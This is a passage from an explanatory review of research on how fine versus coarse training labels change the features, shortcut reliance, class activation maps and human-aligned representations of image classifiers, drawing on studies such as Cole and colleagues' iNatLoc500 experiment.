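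With 20 breed labels, each class starts at a probability of 0.05. In the "poodle" logit, the coat detectors and the ear detectors each gain 100 × 0.95 = 95 from the 100 poodle photographs. The ear detectors also lose 900 × 0.05 = 45 from the 900 photographs of the other nine dog breeds, which have the same ears, so their net gain is 50. The coat detectors therefore start out growing almost twice as fast as the ear detectors, whereas under coarse labels they grew a tenth as fast. If the response to the coat reaches 4, the network will classify the close-up as a dog despite the cat-like pattern.

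The example with ten breeds illustrates the mechanism but doesn't satisfy the theorem, because a response of 0.4 is weak but not close to zero. The theorem requires k to be at least about log(d) to the 20th power and at most d to the power of 0.4. If the unstated constants are 1, no k meets both conditions for any d from 3 to about 10¹²². *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* suggests that the result probably holds under wider conditions, but the proof does not cover datasets of realistic size.

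### Pretraining on ImageNet-21k

The same researchers tested the idea on ImageNet-21k, which contains 12.7 million photographs with labels from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. They pretrained vision transformers on the same photographs with labels from six levels of the hierarchy. They then adapted each network to the 1,000 classes of standard ImageNet by fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network, and separately by linear probing, which trains only a new final layer. Linear probing therefore depends more directly on the features learned in pretraining.

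| Classes in pretraining | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy with linear probing |
|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% | 81.45% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% | 78.33% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% | 75.66% |
| 519 | 77.53% | 68.95% |
| 160 | 75.53% | 63.65% |
| 38 | 72.75% | 57.35% |

Accuracy falls with every step towards coarser labels, by 9.8 points in total after fine-tuning and 24.1 points with linear probing. Hong and colleagues note that pretraining on ImageNet-21k with about 1,000 classes was hardly better than training on standard ImageNet alone, although it has about ten times as many photographs.

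These results fit the theory but test it only weakly. The theorem concerns a final task coarser than the pretraining labels, but three of the six label sets have fewer classes than standard ImageNet. A network pretrained on 38 broad classes was never trained to tell dog breeds apart, so almost any theory would predict that it does poorly on a task that includes them.

In a second experiment, which is closer to the theorem, the final task was to decide whether a photograph shows a living thing. Networks trained only on that question had an error rate of 7.90%. Pretraining on 38 classes reduced it to 7.55%, on 519 classes to 6.97%, and on all 21,843 classes to 6.56%. The finest labels removed about a sixth of the errors, which is consistent with the claim that they help mainly on a minority of hard images. Each level had only one pretraining run, so small differences between neighbouring levels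 may be due to chance. The experiment also measured only accuracy, so it does not show which features produced the improvement.

Using more classes seems to help only when the classes correspond to something visible in the images. In a third experiment, on 500,000 photographs of living things from iNaturalist, the final task was to sort the photographs into 11 broad groups. Pretraining on those 11 groups gave an error rate of 5.25%. Pretraining on 1,103 classes from the biological hierarchy reduced it to 4.79%, but pretraining on 1,408 random classes raised it to 6.10%.

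### Simplicity bias

In Hong and colleagues' model, all features are equally easy to extract and differ only in how often they occur. Networks also favour simple features over complex ones that are just as common, which is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. For example, a simple boundary based on colour separates white swans from most bears but misclassifies polar bears. A boundary based on shape would be more complicated but almost always right.

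In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. Images in one class had a zero above a car, and images in the other had a one above a truck. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks tested, reached 95.4% accuracy with only the photographs. But when trained on the joined images, all four networks relied on the digit alone. Replacing the photograph with one from a random image had essentially no effect on their logits.

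The digits were also slightly more reliable than the photographs, but a test on artificial data rules this out as the reason for the preference, at least in small networks. The data had one simple feature that predicted the label with 95% accuracy and several complex features that each predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% accuracy. When the training data also included the simple feature, networks relied on it exclusively and reached only about 95%.

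When two features predict the label equally well, which one a network favours may depend partly on the network before training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on images with two such features, then measured how accurately a linear classifier could read each feature from the network's internal activity. Colour was easier to read than shape when those two were paired, and shape was easier to read than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks.

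The property the network didn't favor was sometimes harder to read from it after training than before, but even properties irrelevant to the task could generally still be read with above-chance accuracy. A network trained on coarse labels may therefore still contain some information about subclasses, even if it doesn't use it to classify.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial images. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) attribute this reliance on artificial images to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature. In artificial data, a feature's simplicity can be measured by counting the straight pieces in a boundary, but there is no agreed way to tell whether a gull's leg colour is simpler than the beach behind it.

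### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. They varied each property independently in artificial data and compared trained networks with a statistically optimal classifier. If a network relied on the more available feature more than the optimal classifier did, they counted the excess as shortcut bias.

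When two features were both 90% predictive, networks relied more on whichever was more available. They also relied too heavily on an 85% predictive feature over a 90% predictive one when the first was 64 times as strong in the input, and deeper networks did so more. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the colour of each shape indicated the label, a standard convolutional network also relied more on the larger shape, even when it was less predictive. Backgrounds often cover more of a photograph than the animal does, which may be one reason networks use them so readily.

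For a two-layer network, Hermann and colleagues derive a rule for how the two properties combine. Let a be a feature's availability and ρ its predictivity, and define μ by

ρ = ½ (1 + erf(μ / √2))

where erf is the error function from statistics. A feature at chance has μ = 0. Predictivities of 80%, 90% and 99% give μ of 0.84, 1.28 and 2.33. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ. A network without the nonlinear step between its layers is equally sensitive to both. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure. The rule therefore indicates which feature the network favours, but not by how much.

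Availability and predictivity may also be harder to separate than this rule implies. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the label increased. When a dataset contained several shortcuts, the measure could miss one that the network learned later.

### Two opposite predictions

The gull and warbler examples showed that a finer task can make a network rely more on the animal or more on its background. In terms of the rule, coarse labels let the network use easy-to-learn background cues with a high μ, and finer labels can lower that μ because animals in sibling classes often live in the same places.

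Finer labels can also lower *a* for the animal, because the marks that separate sibling classes are often small or hard to see. The classifier then becomes more likely to rely on any background cue that still predicts the label.

The table below applies the rule to those two pairs and to fish and birds. It uses invented values: the animal's own features are 99% predictive in every task, the background's availability is 2, and the animal's availability is 1 when the classes look very different and 0.5 when the distinguishing marks are hard to see.

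| Task | Background's predictivity | a × μ for background | a × μ for animal | Favoured feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish or bird | 90% | 2.56 | 2.33 | Background |
| Two gulls on the same beaches | 50% | 0 | 1.16 | Animal |
| Two warblers in different trees | 80% | 1.68 | 1.16 | Background |

The background is less predictive for the warblers than for fish and birds, but its advantage over the animal is larger because differences in plumage are much harder to see than the difference between a fish and a bird. If they were equally easy to see, the animal's product would be 2.33 and the network would rely more on the bird than on the background.

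Similarity between the classes mainly affects how easily a classifier can extract useful features from the animal (their availability), while label granularity also affects how well the background predicts the label (its predictivity). An experiment that changes only the labels can alter both. To interpret its result, researchers need to know how well the background alone predicts the label at each level of the label hierarchy.

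### Limits of the theory

Hong and colleagues' theorem applies equally to features of the object and the background. A common feature is any pattern shared by a coarse class, so for dogs it could be their ears or the lawn they stand on. A network trained with fine labels would still learn the lawn, because in the theorem it learns the common feature as well as the subclass features. A subclass feature could also be part of the background, like the warblers' trees. Learning more features therefore does not necessarily make a network rely more on the object.

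The theorem also assumes a network in which each class has its own detectors. In real networks, classes share detectors, so one for curly hair could contribute to both "poodle" and "sheep". The theorem's training set contains no hard images, and *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* acknowledges that this exaggerates the effect. A real collection of dog photographs will contain some close-ups of fur, which continue to strengthen the breed features after the network has learned the ears.

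Coarse training may change how a network organises its representation, as well as leaving subclass features undeveloped. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compared a network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes with a similar one trained on only four coarse classes. The second network's representation was organised differently, and was not just a smoothed version of the first. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) found that networks trained with a different loss, which pulls images with the same label together, learned subclass features early in training and later lost them. In Hong and colleagues' theory, these features never become strong. Tests during training could distinguish the two accounts, but tests of finished networks can't.

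Pirovano and colleagues challenge the idea that fine labels generally improve coarse classification. They trained small networks on either coarse or fine labels and scored both on the coarse classes. On a set of handwritten Japanese characters, fine labels helped only when there were few training images. With more images, coarse labels gave better results.

The benefit of fine labels also depended on how the fine classes were grouped. Fine labels never helped when the task was to separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks, but they consistently helped when it was to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars. Pirovano and colleagues explain this difference by what they call boundary redundancy. A network can solve the first task by recognizing paws and wheels, so it doesn't need to learn to tell cats from dogs, as it must for the second. They have no general way to measure this redundancy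 in real data. In AlexNet, a larger network, the benefit of fine labels declined again when the network had very many parameters for each training image.

Natural label hierarchies tend to resemble the first grouping because they put similar things together. The result is still compatible with Hong and colleagues' theory that fine labels help on images lacking the common feature. If a test set has few such images, a network trained on fine labels can learn many new features with little or no gain in coarse accuracy.

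## How relabelling the training images changes where a classifier looks

The theory leaves open whether coarser labels make a network rely more on the animal or on its background. In the most direct test, Cole and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the same photographs with labels from six levels of the biological hierarchy and compared the class activation maps. The maps matched the animal's position better with order labels than with species labels. With phylum labels, they broke into fragments and much of the activation moved into the background.

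### The iNatLoc500 experiment

iNatLoc500 contains photographs of 500 animal species from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers upload and identify pictures of wildlife. The 138,000 training images have labels but no boxes. Another 25,000 images, half for validation and half for testing, also have a box around the animal. Five researchers checked about 65,000 candidates for these two sets and rejected almost half, for instance because the box cut off a tail or the photograph showed only footprints. The training images did not go through this check, so the networks learned from messier photographs than those used to test their maps.

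The hierarchy has seven levels, from species to kingdom. Cole and colleagues trained a separate network on the labels of each level except kingdom, where every image has the same label. With order labels, for example, all owls are in one class.

Cole and colleagues started each time with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, already trained on ImageNet. They then trained it for two passes through the iNatLoc500 training images. For each test image, they computed the CAM for the correct class at the level used in training and drew a box around the highlighted area.

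Their score, MaxBoxAccV2, is the average over the 30%, 50% and 70% overlap thresholds. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that a fixed cut-off for highlighted positions, such as 20% of the map's maximum, is misleading because the best cut-off varies between datasets and networks. MaxBoxAccV2 therefore uses whichever cut-off gives the best result over the whole set of images. Cole and colleagues tried 1,000 cut-offs.

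On this scale, an object detector trained directly on the boxes of the validation images scores 83.6, against 42.8 for the fixed central blob.

### Scores at each level

Cole and colleagues tested plain CAM and several variants designed to make the map cover more of the object. HaS and CutMix remove random regions from the training images. ADL suppresses the most informative regions during training, and SPG trains the network with rough object masks made from its own maps.

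| Label level | Classes | Mean images per class | CAM | HaS | SPG | ADL | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 500 | 276 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 58.9 | 60.1 |
| Genus | 317 | 435 | 62.7 | 61.5 | 63.5 | 63.4 | 63.3 |
| Family | 184 | 750 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Order | 61 | 2,262 | 65.4 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 63.9 | 66.7 |
| Class | 18 | 7,666 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
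| Phylum | 5 | 27,599 | 60.3 | 52.1 | 55.6 | 59.8 | 61.1 |

Coarser labels raise CAM's score by up to 5.1 points according to the paper (the rounded scores differ by 5.2), and CutMix's by 6.6. At species level, the five methods differ by at most 1.8 points, so the choice of labels mattered more than the choice of method. Cole and colleagues left a sixth method, ACoL, out of the comparison between levels; it scored only 55.3 at species level.

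Most of these differences are too large to be due to chance. When Cole and colleagues retrained CAM five times at each level with identical settings, the standard deviation of the scores was about 0.2 to 0.8 points. The gap between species and order is far larger than this, but the gap between order and class is not. Training for ten passes through the images instead of two raised the scores, but the intermediate levels still did best.

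At phylum level, HaS and SPG fall well below their species scores, CAM returns to its species score, and ADL and CutMix stay about a point above theirs. For CAM, ADL and CutMix, the coarsest labels therefore give worse boxes than order labels but no worse than species labels.

Classification accuracy generally rises as the labels become coarser. Cole and colleagues describe it as excellent at phylum level, though this is partly because 68% of the training images belong to one phylum. If accuracy is the measure of difficulty, the task becomes easier with almost every step, but the boxes first improve and then get worse, so difficulty alone does not predict how well the maps match the animal.

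### Matching the score with fewer labels

Cole and colleagues also trained on random samples with a fixed number of images per class. With 50 images from each of the 184 families (9,200 in total), CAM matched the score of the species network, which was trained on all 138,000 labelled images, 15 times as many.

The result also helps to rule out that coarser labels improve the maps only by putting more images in each class. The family network in this test had only 50 images per class, against an average of 276 for the species network. Its classes were also equal in size, whereas in the full dataset the largest order has 161 times as many images as the smallest. Coarse labels can therefore do well without large or unequal classes.

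Having fewer classes may also explain the better boxes, since there are only 184 families but 500 species. Merging the species at random into 61 groups of the same sizes as the orders would test this. If the random groups also improved the boxes, the biological hierarchy would not be the reason. Cole and colleagues report no such control.

### Why species labels gave larger boxes

Cole and colleagues found that, across the 12,500 validation images, the predicted box was typically larger than the true one with species-level labels, and its size approached the true size as the labels became coarser. Researchers had commonly assumed that finer labels would instead make a network highlight a smaller part of the object, because only small details separate sibling classes. Cole and colleagues knew of no earlier test of this assumption.

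The ratio of activation inside the true bounding box to activation outside it rose as the labels became coarser, but fell sharply at the coarsest level. This ratio does not depend on a cut-off.

Neither measurement shows that the species network uses a larger area of the image, as an invented example makes clear. Suppose an owl's face fills 5% of a photograph, the rest of its body 20% and the background 75%, and the true box fits the owl exactly. Two networks produce these average map values:

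| Training labels | Face | Rest of body | Background | Activation inside ÷ outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Order | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1.87 |

The species map has a sharper peak on the face, as the old assumption predicts. But to include the whole owl in the box, the cut-off has to fall between 0.15 and 0.20. The same cut-off has to be used for every image, so in many photographs some of the background will exceed it and the box will be too large. With order labels, any cut-off between 0.15 and 0.80 works. The ratio of activation also more than doubles, although the background values are the same.

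The safest reading of the real measurements is that coarser labels, up to a point, make the whole animal stand out more from its surroundings. This agrees with the theory that coarse labels favour features common to many species, since an outline or a feathered body covers more of the animal than a wing bar does. Box size can't show whether the species network relies most on a small detail.

### Fragmented maps at the coarsest level

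At coarser levels, the highlighted area splits into many separate patches. Based on this and the collapse in the activation ratio, Cole and colleagues suggested that the phylum networks tend to use global properties of the image, such as whether it shows land or water, more than the animal itself. Such properties can still help classify images, which would explain why accuracy remains high.

Choe and colleagues had already worked out when a background should defeat this kind of localisation. They treat a CAM network as a classifier of small patches whose scores it averages over the image. Each patch's score then approximates the probability of the label given that patch alone. For a photograph of a duck, the ratio that matters is

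α = p(duck | feet) / p(duck | water)

Suppose 80% of water patches in a collection come from duck photographs, but only 60% of patches showing duck-like feet do, because other birds have similar feet. Then α is 0.75, and any cut-off low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Choe and colleagues prove that no cut-off can separate object from background perfectly in such a case, even if the network estimates every probability exactly.

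The same reasoning shows why very broad classes are a problem. If photographs contain similar amounts of background, the average probability of a class given a background patch is about equal to the class's share of the images. The largest phylum has 68% of the images, so a patch that proves the animal's phylum, with a probability of 1, can score at most about 1.5 times as high as the average background patch. For the largest order, which has 17% of the images, the limit is almost 6 times. Real networks only approximate these probabilities, but by this calculation the animal can stand out from the background much less at phylum level than at order level.

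The suggestion about land and water is harder to assess because Cole and colleagues offer it as an example and did not test which global properties the networks used. Water does not separate phyla cleanly, since fish, birds and mammals all belong to one phylum, the chordates. The phylum maps also highlight the animal in many images, as CAM's score of 60.3 is well above that of the centred blob.

The evidence for background use comes only from maps, which do not measure causal effects. A more direct test would be to cover the animals and measure how much of its accuracy the phylum network retained.

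### Averaging maps instead of retraining

A network trained on species can also produce a map for a broader group without retraining. Cole and colleagues averaged the CAMs of all species in the same genus, family or higher group as the animal in the photograph. Earlier researchers had found that such averaging improved boxes on CUB, the bird dataset, but not on ImageNet.

On iNatLoc500, averaging a species network's maps lowered the score at every step, from 60.2 for the single species map to 59.8 for genus, 58.6 for family, 55.0 for order, 48.8 for class and 40.1 for phylum, which is below the centred blob's score. The improvement from coarse labels therefore comes from training on them.

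The formula for CAM suggests why the broadest averages do so badly. A map is a weighted sum of feature maps, so the average of several species' maps (before any rescaling) equals one map made with the average of their weights:

average map at p = Σₖ w̄ₖ fₖ(p)

Under the usual loss, each training image raises some classes' weights for a feature and lowers others' by the same total amount. These changes cancel when averaged over all 500 species, so the average weight stays near its random starting value. The largest phylum contains roughly two thirds of the species, so much of what the network learned also cancels in that phylum's average. The species network may therefore still rely on the animal even if its averaged map at phylum level is poor.

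### Birds, aircraft and ImageNet

Cole and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on three other datasets. CUB had no label hierarchy, so they built one from the biological classification and kept the 184 bird classes they could match to a single species. Coarser labels raised the CAM score on CUB by 4.4 points, and the score did not fall at the coarsest level. Since every CUB image shows a bird, the broadest labels available are orders, and the CAM score on iNatLoc500 was also still rising at the order level.

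Coarser labels also raised the score by 4.3 points on FGVC-Aircraft, which sorts photographs of aircraft by manufacturer, family and variant, so the effect is not limited to animals. It is less clear why manufacturer labels should help, because one company's aircraft can differ greatly in shape.

Coarser labels brought no benefit on ImageNet. Cole and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet's hierarchy, which, like that of OpenImages, does not measure specificity consistently. Some classes are many levels below the root and others only a few, so the researchers merged only the deepest classes at each step. After a few steps, some labels may be much broader while others haven't changed. The researchers also had to delete links wherever a class had more than one parent, which left 927 classes.

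Pretraining is another possible explanation. If the ImageNet networks started from the same pretrained ResNet-50 as the others, they had already learned all 1,000 fine classes from these photographs. A short period of training on coarser labels may do little to change what they learned. The experiment cannot separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of an uneven hierarchy.

### The influence of pretraining and tuning

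Pretraining also limits what can be concluded about learning from the iNatLoc500 result. ImageNet's classes include many individual bird species and dog breeds, so even the phylum network started with features that can separate fine classes. All six networks had the same starting point, so pretraining alone cannot explain the differences between them, but it may have made those differences larger or smaller. Networks trained from random weights could respond to the labels quite differently.

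The kind of pretraining affects maps even when the labels stay the same. *Unsupervised Object Localization with Representer Point Selection* (2023) compared a network pretrained on class labels with one pretrained by MoCo v2, a self-supervised method that uses no labels. The class-label network's maps covered only the most prominent features of the object, while the MoCo v2 network's maps covered the object more completely. Coarser labels might therefore improve the maps less for a species network that started from MoCo v2.

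Cole and colleagues tuned the learning rate for localisation, which could also have favoured some levels over others. For CAM, tuning does not explain the gap between species and order, because only the genus network had a different rate. A wider search over 30 combinations of settings raised the species score only from 60.2 to 60.8. On CUB and FGVC-Aircraft, they kept settings that earlier researchers had chosen for CUB's original fine labels, and coarser labels still did better.

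Using true boxes to choose networks may matter more for the overall level of the scores. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), CAM found about 70% of the birds in CUB when true boxes were used to choose the trained network, but only about 30% when class labels were used. Most people who train a classifier have no boxes and choose the most accurate version. Their networks may produce maps that match the animal far less well than those of Cole and colleagues, and nobody has shown that order labels would still score higher in that case.

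### Transformers and self-supervised networks

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the iNatLoc500 experiment with a vision transformer or a self-supervised network. Several newer studies are similar but do not vary the level of the labels.

*EnGraf-Net* (2025) describes one network with a branch trained on fine labels, another trained on coarse labels and a third that combines the two. In its example Grad-CAM images, the fine branch highlights areas on the object, while the combined branch also highlights some of the surroundings. The images neither confirm nor contradict the earlier result, because there are only a few of them, they have no scores, and the branches belong to one network. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) measures the share of each map that falls on the background, but compares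 networks tuned on class labels with networks tuned on captions.

Relabelling the training images would also change little in many recent localisation methods. *TriLite* (2026) freezes a pretrained transformer and trains only the parts added to it. A transformer pretrained with DINO, a self-supervised method, gave better bounding boxes than one with the same architecture pretrained on class labels for the same ImageNet photographs. *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut* (2022) likewise freezes a DINO network and uses the class labels only to train a linear classifier on top. Coarser labels would change how that classifier weighs the network's features, but not the features themselves. To test whether labels change what a transformer learns, a repeat of the experiment would have to train the whole network at each level of the hierarchy.

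## How relabelling the training images changes the features a network learns

The maps from iNatLoc500 show where a network's evidence lies, but not which visual properties the network uses there. Other researchers have also kept the images and changed the labels, then measured how accurately the trained networks separate classes and which images they represent as similar. The results seem to conflict. Fine labels tend to make a network encode more detail, while coarse labels often make it group images more as people do.

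### Fine labels for a coarse question

In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) trained networks on five sets of photographs, once with coarse labels and once with fine ones. The two architectures differed only in the size of the final layer. The researchers then tested both networks on the coarse labels, replacing each class the fine network predicted with the coarse class that contains it, so a basset classified as a chihuahua still counted as a correct "dog".

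| Task | Coarse classes | Fine classes | Accuracy with coarse labels | Accuracy with fine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animals or vehicles | 2 | 10 | 98.42% | 99.20% |
| CIFAR-100, all groups | 20 | 100 | 85.04% | 85.05% |
| CIFAR-100, animal groups | 10 | 50 | 81.42% | 83.44% |
| ImageNet, dogs or cats | 2 | 10 | 92.68% | 94.67% |
| ImageNet, fruit or vegetables | 2 | 17 | 89.65% | 93.15% |

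Fine labels removed about half the errors on CIFAR-10 and a third of those on fruit and vegetables, but made no difference on the full CIFAR-100. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the fine-label accuracy for dogs and cats as 94.87%.) On CIFAR-10 and both ImageNet tasks, a network trained on 40% of the photographs with fine labels beat one trained on all of them with coarse labels.

Chen and colleagues explain the gain much as Hong and colleagues later did with their theorem. In Chen and colleagues' example, a network trained with coarse labels recognises cats by their whiskers alone, so it fails when the whiskers are hidden, while a network trained with breed labels can still use the ears and tail.

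This explanation fits CIFAR-10, where the coarse network classified 99.9% of its training images correctly and so had little left to learn. It fits the ImageNet tasks less well. The coarse networks still got 6% to 8% of their training images wrong, so they had not found a single feature that classified every image correctly. Fine labels raised training accuracy too, from 91.8% to 95.4% for fruit and vegetables. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine labels also help by giving the network more hints about which features to learn.

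A network with more output classes has more weights, which might partly explain the fine networks' higher accuracy, so the researchers added an extra layer to the coarse networks. This changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points on two tasks, lowered it on two, and raised it by 1.29 points on the full CIFAR-100, where fine labels had not helped. They also tried dropout, which switches off random features during training so that a network cannot depend on only a few. With dropout, the coarse network reached 89.93% on fruit and vegetables, more than three points below the fine network without dropout.

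The gain also depends on the fine labels being accurate. When Chen and colleagues randomised each CIFAR-10 fine label with a probability of 10%, keeping every image in its correct coarse class, accuracy fell to 98.12%, below the 98.42% for coarse labels. Extra classes alone therefore don't produce the gain. But wrong labels may themselves reduce accuracy, because the network has to memorise them, so the test doesn't measure the effect of classes that are meaningless but harmless.

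### When fine labels help most

The benefit of training with fine labels depended on which fine classes shared a coarse label. Chen and colleagues grouped the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two coarse classes in ten different ways. The natural grouping, animals and vehicles, gained the least from fine labels, 0.78 percentage points. The largest gain was 2.78 points, from 93.44% to 96.22%, when one coarse class contained planes, cars, cats and deer and the other contained birds, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. That grouping separates cats from dogs, so the network needs features that distinguish them whether it is trained with coarse or fine labels.

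Pirovano and colleagues' idea of boundary redundancy predicts this order. Chen and colleagues propose a measure for it, the average confusion ratio:

ratio = average confusion between fine classes in different coarse classes / average confusion between sibling classes

Confusion between two classes is the number of test images of one class that the network assigns to the other. If a network confuses cats with dogs 40 times and cats with trucks twice, the ratio is lower when cats and dogs share a coarse class than when they are in different ones. Fine labels generally helped more when the ratio was higher. Calculating the ratio requires a network already trained on the fine labels, so it is more useful for explaining a gain than for predicting one.

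Fine labels also seemed to help less as the number of coarse classes grew. On subsets of CIFAR-100 with 5, 10, 15 and 20 coarse classes, the gains were 2.69, 2.02, 0.16 and 0.01 points. Chen and colleagues propose that a task with many coarse classes already requires most of the useful features. However, the smallest subset consists of five groups of mammals, and the larger ones add fish and insects, then flowers and vehicles. The classes became less alike as their number grew, so either change could explain the decline.

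### Coarse and fine labels in one network

In *Your "Flamingo" is My "Bird"*, Chang and colleagues trained a single network on both kinds of label at once. They used photographs from CUB labelled by order and by family. Two final layers read the same features, one to predict the order and the other to predict the family, and training minimised

loss = α × order loss + β × family loss

With the weight of the order loss (α) fixed at 1, order accuracy rose steadily as Chang and colleagues increased the weight of the family loss (β) from 0 to 1, because features learned for the fine task helped the coarse one. When they increased α instead, family accuracy fell steadily, because the coarse features interfered with the fine task. They explain that a network has to analyse small, subtle regions to make fine distinctions, and that these regions also carry information about the order.

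They then compared one network shared by all label levels with a separate network for each. The accuracies below are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Label level | Classes | Shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | Order | 13 | 95.38% | 95.13% |
| CUB birds | Family | 38 | 87.70% | 89.70% |
| CUB birds | Species | 200 | 74.24% | 78.31% |
| Aircraft | Manufacturer | 30 | 90.82% | 90.69% |
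| Aircraft | Family | 70 | 88.73% | 89.23% |
| Aircraft | Variant | 100 | 86.26% | 88.10% |
| Cars | Type | 9 | 95.30% | 95.24% |
| Cars | Model | 196 | 88.66% | 89.14% |

The shared network scored about four points lower on bird species, a drop far larger than the variation between runs. It also scored lower on aircraft variants and car models, but those drops were smaller and less certain. At the coarsest level, it scored higher on all three datasets, but by no more than 0.25 points, which is within the variation between runs. This comparison is therefore much stronger evidence that sharing harms fine classification than that it helps coarse classification.

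A shared network also has to fit three tasks into one set of features, and that alone could explain the harm. Another of Chang and colleagues' networks makes this less likely. Like the shared network, it had 600 features, but it divided them into three blocks of 200, one for each label level. Species accuracy rose from 74.24% to 77.46%, even though the species classifier had a third as many features to use. The harm seems to come from making the same features serve more than one level.

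The final design gives the best evidence that fine features help coarse classification. It lets the order and family classifiers use features from the finer blocks as well as their own, without letting them alter the finer blocks directly. Order accuracy rose from 95.63% to 96.37% and family accuracy from 88.50% to 90.39%. On the aircraft, manufacturer accuracy rose from 90.73% to 93.04%. Some of the gain may come from using more features, since the order classifier had 600 instead of 200.

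Chang and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps for a few birds. In the shared network, the maps for order, family and species highlight similar parts of the image. In the final design, they highlight regions of different sizes. The design may produce some of this difference, because it gives each classifier a different set of features. Chang and colleagues report no scores for the maps and show no maps from the separate networks, which would be the closest match to the iNatLoc500 experiment.

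### Similarity as people judge it

Accuracy measures whether a network can separate two classes, but not whether it represents a dalmatian as more like a poodle than like a truck. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos et al., 2018) compares how two networks and people judge the similarity of images. One network learned the 1,000 ImageNet labels, many as specific as "dalmatian", and the other learned 308 everyday labels, such as "dog", for the same classes. People rated the similarity of 7,140 pairs of images. Similarities in the network with everyday labels accounted for 57% of the variation in these ratings, compared with 38% for the network with ImageNet labels.

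The first network already existed and the second was trained from scratch, so they may have differed in more than their labels. But when Peterson and colleagues added the everyday labels and tuned only the last block of the existing network, its figure also rose to 57%. A more serious problem is that an earlier study had reached a similar figure with a comparable network trained only on the fine labels.

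### Splitting ImageNet into 2 to 64 classes

Mehta and Bonner took the idea much further in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*. They wanted to vary the number of classes without depending on an uneven label hierarchy, so they derived the classes from the features of an already trained network. They mainly used AlexNet, which was an early ImageNet classifier, and CLIP, which learned to match photographs with captions.

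The researchers passed 1.26 million ImageNet photographs through the source network, which converts each photograph into a long list of numbers. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the lists vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. For CLIP, the first direction separates natural objects from manufactured ones, and the second has big cats at one end and fruit on branches at the other.

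Each direction gives every photograph a score. The researchers cut the scores at the median, so half the photographs get a 1 and half a 0. With n directions, a photograph's class is its string of n ones and zeros:

number of classes = 2ⁿ

Each direction splits the photographs at their median score, so one direction gives two classes and six give 64. Three directions give eight classes, and a photograph that scores above the first median, below the second and above the third belongs to class 101. The classes differ in size because photographs in the upper half on one direction can be more likely to fall in the upper half on another. The eight CLIP classes range from about 94,000 to 221,000 photographs.

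The source network supplies only these labels. Mehta and Bonner trained new networks, similar in design to AlexNet, from random weights to predict them. For comparison, they used the same design, photographs and training procedure to train networks on the original 1,000 ImageNet labels. They trained three copies in each condition, which makes this a cleaner comparison than that of Peterson and colleagues.

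### Eight classes against a thousand

Mehta and Bonner used representational similarity analysis to measure how closely the similarities between images in each network matched those in brain recordings and in people's judgements. The human brain recordings were fMRI scans of eight people, and the comparison used the 907 photographs that all eight had viewed. The animal recordings came from electrodes in two macaques. In the higher visual areas of both species, networks trained on as few as eight classes fitted the recordings as well as the 1,000-class network or better. In the early visual areas, training made little difference, and for macaques an untrained network fitted best.

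The behavioural comparison used 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people, who chose the odd one out from sets of three pictures. The dataset's creators had condensed these choices into 66 numbers for each of 1,854 concepts, such as gorilla, engine and asparagus. The coarse networks matched this human data clearly better than the 1,000-class network did. When each concept's similarities to the others were compared separately, the eight-class network fitted the human data better for 82% of the concepts. The average fit improved in all ten broad groups examined, most for living things and least for body parts and clothing.

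The eight-class network even fitted the judgments better than CLIP, which supplied its labels, and better than DINOv3, a large self-supervised network. Mehta and Bonner did not test these differences statistically. Networks trained with coarse labels on only 10,000 photographs fitted better than the 1,000-class network trained on a million.

Two features of the behavioural test may favour coarse training. First, the researchers averaged each network's response over all the pictures of a concept before the comparison, which removes differences between individual gorillas, for example, and between their surroundings. Second, people choosing an odd one out know what the objects are, so their judgments reflect both visual and conceptual similarity. Someone who puts asparagus with a banana rather than with a pencil may be thinking of food, not appearance.

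### Which coarse classes work

When Mehta and Bonner made the same kind of coarse splits from raw pixel values, the classes reflected properties such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these classes fitted the higher visual areas worse than an untrained network did, so coarseness alone was not enough to produce a good fit.

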